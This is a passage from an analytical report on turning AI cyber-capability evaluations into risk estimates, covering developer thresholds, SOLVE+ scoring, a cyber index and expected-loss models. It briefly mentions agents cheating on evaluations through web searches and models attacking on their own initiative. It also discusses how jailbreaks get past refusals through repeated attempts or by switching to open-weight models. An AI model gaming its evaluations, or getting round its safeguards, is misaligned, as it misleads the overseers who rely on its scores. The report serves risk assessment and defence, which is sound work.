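AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and says it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. Its evaluators now have to justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. A partial solution is to replace internet access with a local copy of the tools and reference works that agents are likely to need. This would also block most of the cheating that Kouremetis and colleagues saw, nearly all of which involved web searches. But an agent might need something the evaluators left out, and its score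 would then be too low.

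## How can separate results be turned into an estimate of risk?

The cyber risk from an AI model depends on how many people would attack with it, how often they would succeed and how much harm each success would do. No test measures all three. Developers mostly avoid the calculation by setting thresholds, which are dangerous levels of ability defined in advance. A model that reaches a threshold needs closer study or stronger safeguards.

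### What developers' thresholds count

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, compares four kinds of threshold in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Risk thresholds limit the likelihood or severity of harm, which matter most but are very hard to estimate. Capability thresholds describe what a model can do, and outcome thresholds describe a harmful event it could help cause. Most developers use capability thresholds for cyber risks.

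Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days "of all severity levels" in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. The level below, High, is for models that remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations".

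Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, has a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it helps attackers with "high impact cyber attacks" enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has no cyber threshold. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The Forum's January 2026 list included an Anthropic threshold for "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but Anthropic rewrote the policy in February. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it publishes to comply with a California law. As a result, the policy's regular Risk Reports must cover the threats in its own table but can leave out cyberattacks.

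The table compares these thresholds with Meta's, as the Forum listed them in January.

| Threshold | Whole attacks | Deceiving people | Scale | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Yes, as one way to qualify | No | Yes | Some targets "reasonably hardened" |
| OpenAI, Critical | Yes, as one of two conditions | No | Many critical systems | Hardened targets |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Attacks in general | No | Severe harm | No |
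| Meta, Cyber 1 to 3 | Yes | Fraud and scams | Widespread economic damage | Well-protected targets, and exploits that work before defenders can patch |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | No cyber threshold | – | – | – |

Deception as a route to severe harm and the race to patch appear only in Meta's thresholds. No company's thresholds subtract the benefit to defenders. Google mentions automated defence elsewhere, but only as a reason not to demand stronger protection against theft of such a model.

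The wording also leaves a lot to judgement. Developers describe a model's help with words such as "significant" and "material", and the Forum acknowledges that they have not agreed on what these mean. Most thresholds concern low-skilled attackers, although the Forum notes that highly skilled groups could do the greatest harm. An online post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects to the automation requirement in OpenAI's High level because models might greatly strengthen human attackers before they can automate anything. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

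### The evidence for calling Astra Critical

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold under the existing wording. Almost all the evidence it published then was about exploit development: the ExploitBench scores, the escape from a hardened browser, and a set of vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system that Astra combined to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. The announcement includes no results from a cyber range.

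This evidence fits the condition about zero-days, and meeting one condition is enough for the Critical label. But the condition requires "many" critical systems and the published examples involve only a few products, so outsiders have to trust that OpenAI's unpublished evidence covers enough others. The label is also little help in judging whether Astra could deceive an employee or stay hidden in a network. AISI's Zero Energy results, which came three months later, are more relevant to the condition about whole attacks. They don't establish whether it is met, because the range had no active defenders and the agents started with access to the internal network.

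### Building a threat model

A threat model describes who might attack, how, and where an AI model would help. The Frontier Model Forum recommends starting from a severe outcome and working through the stages of the attack, using the kill chain or ATT&CK as a guide. Developers state the skills and resources they assume the attacker has, identify the stages that hold the attacker back, and choose evaluations for those stages. They then update the threat model as attackers change their methods.

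For example, a gang that wants to hold the hypothetical bus company to ransom might be able to write the malware but struggle to find its way around company networks. For this threat, evaluators would choose a cyber range over ExploitBench.

The weak step is deciding what score would show that a model removes the bottleneck. If a model completes a range in 6 of 10 runs, that does not establish that the gang could use it to attack real bus companies. The Forum lists how to translate test performance into risk as an open question. It recommends judging several kinds of evidence together, but says it is unclear which combination would be enough. One benchmark it suggests for this purpose is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix ordinary programming problems, a very different task from carrying out a ransom attack.

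A threat model also covers only the attacks its designers thought of, and it doesn't show how likely those attacks are. Developers can study past disasters such as the Morris worm and NotPetya, but an AI-assisted attack may not resemble them.

### Scoring a scenario with SOLVE+

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a way to score the difficulty of a whole attack. Evaluators split a scenario into steps and score each step from 0 to 10 on five capabilities: vulnerability research, exploit development, reconnaissance, operational security and social engineering. They score a sixth capability, planning, once for the whole scenario.

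If the five scores for a step are *c*₁ to *c*₅, the step's difficulty is

ln(e^*c*₁ + e^*c*₂ + … + e^*c*₅ − 4),

where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. Subtracting 4 ensures that capabilities with a score of zero add nothing. The hardest capability largely determines the result. A step with 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security scores 3.2, and one with 3.0 for both scores 3.7.

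If the scenario has *n* steps with difficulties *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and a planning score of *P*, its total is

*P*/5 + ln(e^*s*₁ + … + e^*s*ₙ − (*n* − 1)).

Irregular applied this method to a ten-step scenario that MITRE built from the methods of APT29, a Russian espionage group. The hardest step, lateral movement, scored 3.4. Planning scored 4.2 and contributed 0.84 of the total score of 5.4. That total puts the scenario in the Medium band, meaning an experienced security researcher should be able to manage it.

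Irregular acknowledges that the scale is subjective and the total is coarse. It uses reference descriptions and peer review to make the scores more consistent, and recommends reporting each step's score. The scores also describe difficulty for people, but a step that is hard for a person may be easy for a model.

The formula's treatment of stealth is a larger problem for estimating risk. A step with 6.0 for exploit development and 4.0 for operational security scores 6.1, so the need to stay hidden barely raises the difficulty. But if an attacker builds the exploit and then sets off an alarm, the whole attack may fail. A risk estimate would need a separate probability of avoiding detection, which SOLVE+ doesn't provide. It also doesn't cover how often anyone would attempt the scenario or how much damage it would do.

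### Averaging two scores

The consultancy Booz Allen (2026) publishes a Cyber Weapon Index that reduces each model's results to one number:

index = (vulnerability research score + kill chain score) ÷ 2.

The vulnerability research score measures whether a model can find flaws in compiled software without the source code. The kill chain score measures how far a model gets in an intrusion, from first access to full administrative control of a network, with and without a login. Booz Allen checks the results against network traffic and security logs, so a model gets no credit for false claims. In the 28 October update, Claude Opus 5 ranked first of 30 models and took full control of the test network in every attempt.

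Averaging the two scores is the weak step, because nothing shows that they deserve equal weight. A model that scores 90 and 10 gets an index of 50, the same as a model that scores 50 on both. The balanced model is probably more dangerous for an attack that needs both skills, while the uneven model is probably more dangerous in the hands of a gang that can already navigate networks and lacks only a vulnerability.

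Refusals also make the ranking harder to interpret. Booz Allen marks models that refused to carry out attacks, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8. Their kill chain scores may reflect their safeguards more than their ability. The index leaves out deception and anything the attacker does after taking control, so it is better suited to tracking models over time than to estimating harm.

### From test results to expected losses

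A quantitative risk model estimates harm. Its designers split an attack scenario into factors, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success, and ask experts to estimate what each would be without AI. They then show the experts an AI model's test results and ask how each estimate should change. Because the experts give ranges, a computer can draw a value from every range thousands of times and calculate the loss each time, producing a spread of possible losses.

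A simple version uses four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success.

In an invented example, a model doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 20 | 40 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 10% |
| Loss per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
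| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $40 million |

The loss rises fourfold, although neither change is more than a doubling. Google DeepMind's cost differential score would show that attacks had become cheaper, but not how many more to expect.

The weak step is the experts' judgement of how much a test result should change each factor. Suppose the original 5% came from a 25% chance of getting in, a 40% chance of reaching the goal before defenders react, and a 50% chance that the victim pays. A model that doubles the chance of getting in raises the total to 10%. But if the same model is so easy to detect that it halves the chance of reaching the goal before defenders react, the total falls back to 5%. An exploitation test could inform only the estimate for getting in, so the experts would have little evidence for the other two.

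Even modest uncertainty about each factor makes the range of possible losses very wide. If each input in the "With AI" column could be half or double the value shown, the loss could be anywhere from $2.5 million to $640 million. Those extremes require all four errors to be in the same direction, which is unlikely. If each input has a 95% chance of lying within its range, and the errors are independent and evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range for the loss is about $10 million to $160 million. But the errors may not be independent, because attacks that are more successful than expected will probably attract more attackers too.

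The ratio of losses with and without AI is less uncertain than the loss itself, because the number of attackers and the loss per success are the same in both columns and cancel out. If only the two effects of AI are uncertain, each by the same factor of two, the 95% range for the increase is 1.5 to 11 times. This range is still wide, but unlike the range in dollars, it excludes the possibility that the model makes no difference.

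An expected loss can also understate the importance of rare disasters. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an attack that costs $10 billion adds $10 million to the expected yearly loss, as much as all the ordinary attacks in the example without AI. A government might care far more about the disaster, because an insurer or a bank loan can cover a $200,000 loss but not the collapse of a payment system.

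### Safeguards as a factor

These estimates assume that attackers can use the model freely. To include safeguards, the calculation needs the share of the added harm that they prevent. OpenAI's refusal rates in tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around safeguards, were 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates seem like convenient stand-ins for that share. Using them would reduce the $30 million that AI adds to the yearly loss in the invented example to about $2.6 million with Astra's safeguards and $12.3 million with Sol's.

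A refusal rate is measured per request, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. The per-request rate can also overstate an attacker's chance of success, because an attack may need dozens of successful requests and the provider may ban the account before the attacker has made them. OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring to catch what the model doesn't refuse.

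The requests that get through also differ in how much harm they allow. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale that scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. One jailbreak that works for almost any task could allow more harm than hundreds that each reveal a minor detail. If a test set of 100 requests included one such jailbreak, a model could refuse the other 99 and score a 99% refusal rate even though its safeguards had effectively failed.

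Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability that became public in December 2021, to show why existing tools matter. Just before then, a jailbreak that led a model to find the vulnerability would have been very serious. The same jailbreak would score zero now, since every scanner detects the flaw. Blocking the request today would count towards a refusal rate but prevent almost no harm.

Attackers can also respond to a refusal by switching models. Booz Allen found that GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model that users can run on their own computers without a provider's monitoring, could carry out attacks. Suppose safeguards stop 90% of would-be attackers, but half of those stopped do the same damage with an open-weight model. The safeguards then prevent 45% of the added harm. Google accounts for such switching in its risk assessments, along with the scale of the release and past incidents.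 If a competitor's model is equally capable and less protected, Google considers the added risk of releasing its own model to be lower. That is reasonable for one company's decision, but if every developer reasons this way, the total risk can keep growing while each release appears to add little.

Anthropic's cyber classifiers don't cover fraud or scams that involve no malware, though other classifiers may. A jailbreak test also doesn't measure how often a model attacks someone on its own initiative, so a full estimate of risk would need a separate term for that.

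### Should developers use numbers or thresholds?

The best argument for estimating risk in numbers is that it makes assumptions explicit. Two experts who disagree about whether a model is "significantly" dangerous may not know why. If both estimate the four factors, they may find that they agree about the model and disagree only about how many criminals would use it. Numbers also make it possible to add up many small harms. A model that helps thousands of novices a little may never reach a threshold for sophisticated attacks, but the extra attempts will raise the expected loss.

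Readers may remember the $40 million and forget the range. A developer could also reach an acceptable total by choosing optimistic values for several uncertain inputs, without stating anything obviously false.

Thresholds make it easier to act early. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, more than three weeks before it reached a firm conclusion. It didn't need to estimate the number of attackers or the cost of an attack to do this. Having to agree on those figures first might have delayed the decision until the model was ready for release.

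Thresholds still depend on expert judgement, and experts can differ. Google acknowledges that its assessments involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. It also warns that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

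For now, thresholds are better than numerical estimates for deciding when to stop and add protection, because the estimates are too uncertain to support a fixed limit on losses. They are more useful for comparisons, such as judging whether better refusals or faster bans would prevent more harm.

### Checking the estimates against real losses

Researchers could test some of the numbers against insurance claims. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 similar companies and normally receives 50 claims a year for cyberattacks. Even if the risk stayed the same, the yearly number would usually vary between about 36 and 64 by chance. If a risk model predicted a fourfold increase and only 55 claims came in the next year, the prediction would be wrong for those companies, unless their defences had improved a great deal. An increase to 200 would support the prediction but wouldn't prove that AI was the cause.

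Claims also show the loss per successful attack, but they leave out failed attacks, uninsured victims and losses the policy excludes. Records from companies that investigate break-ins could fill in other parts of the calculation, such as how attackers got in and how long they went unnoticed. If AI were mainly making exploits easier to build, the share of break-ins that began with a software vulnerability should rise relative to the share that began with a stolen password. Investigators would also need to record evidence of AI use, which is often hard to find because an AI-written command can look the same as a human-written one.

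Thresholds are harder to check, because they describe what a model could do without safeguards. If attacks don't increase after Astra's release, its safeguards may have worked, or the Critical label may have been too cautious. An open-weight model with similar abilities, which the NCSC expects in 2027, would provide a better test, since attackers could remove its safeguards. Insurers and investigators would need to start keeping comparable records before then, or they'd have no baseline. Even good records would be of little help in estimating how likely the rarest attacks are. Ten years without a disaster are almost as likely if its chance each year is one in a hundred as if it is one in a thousand.
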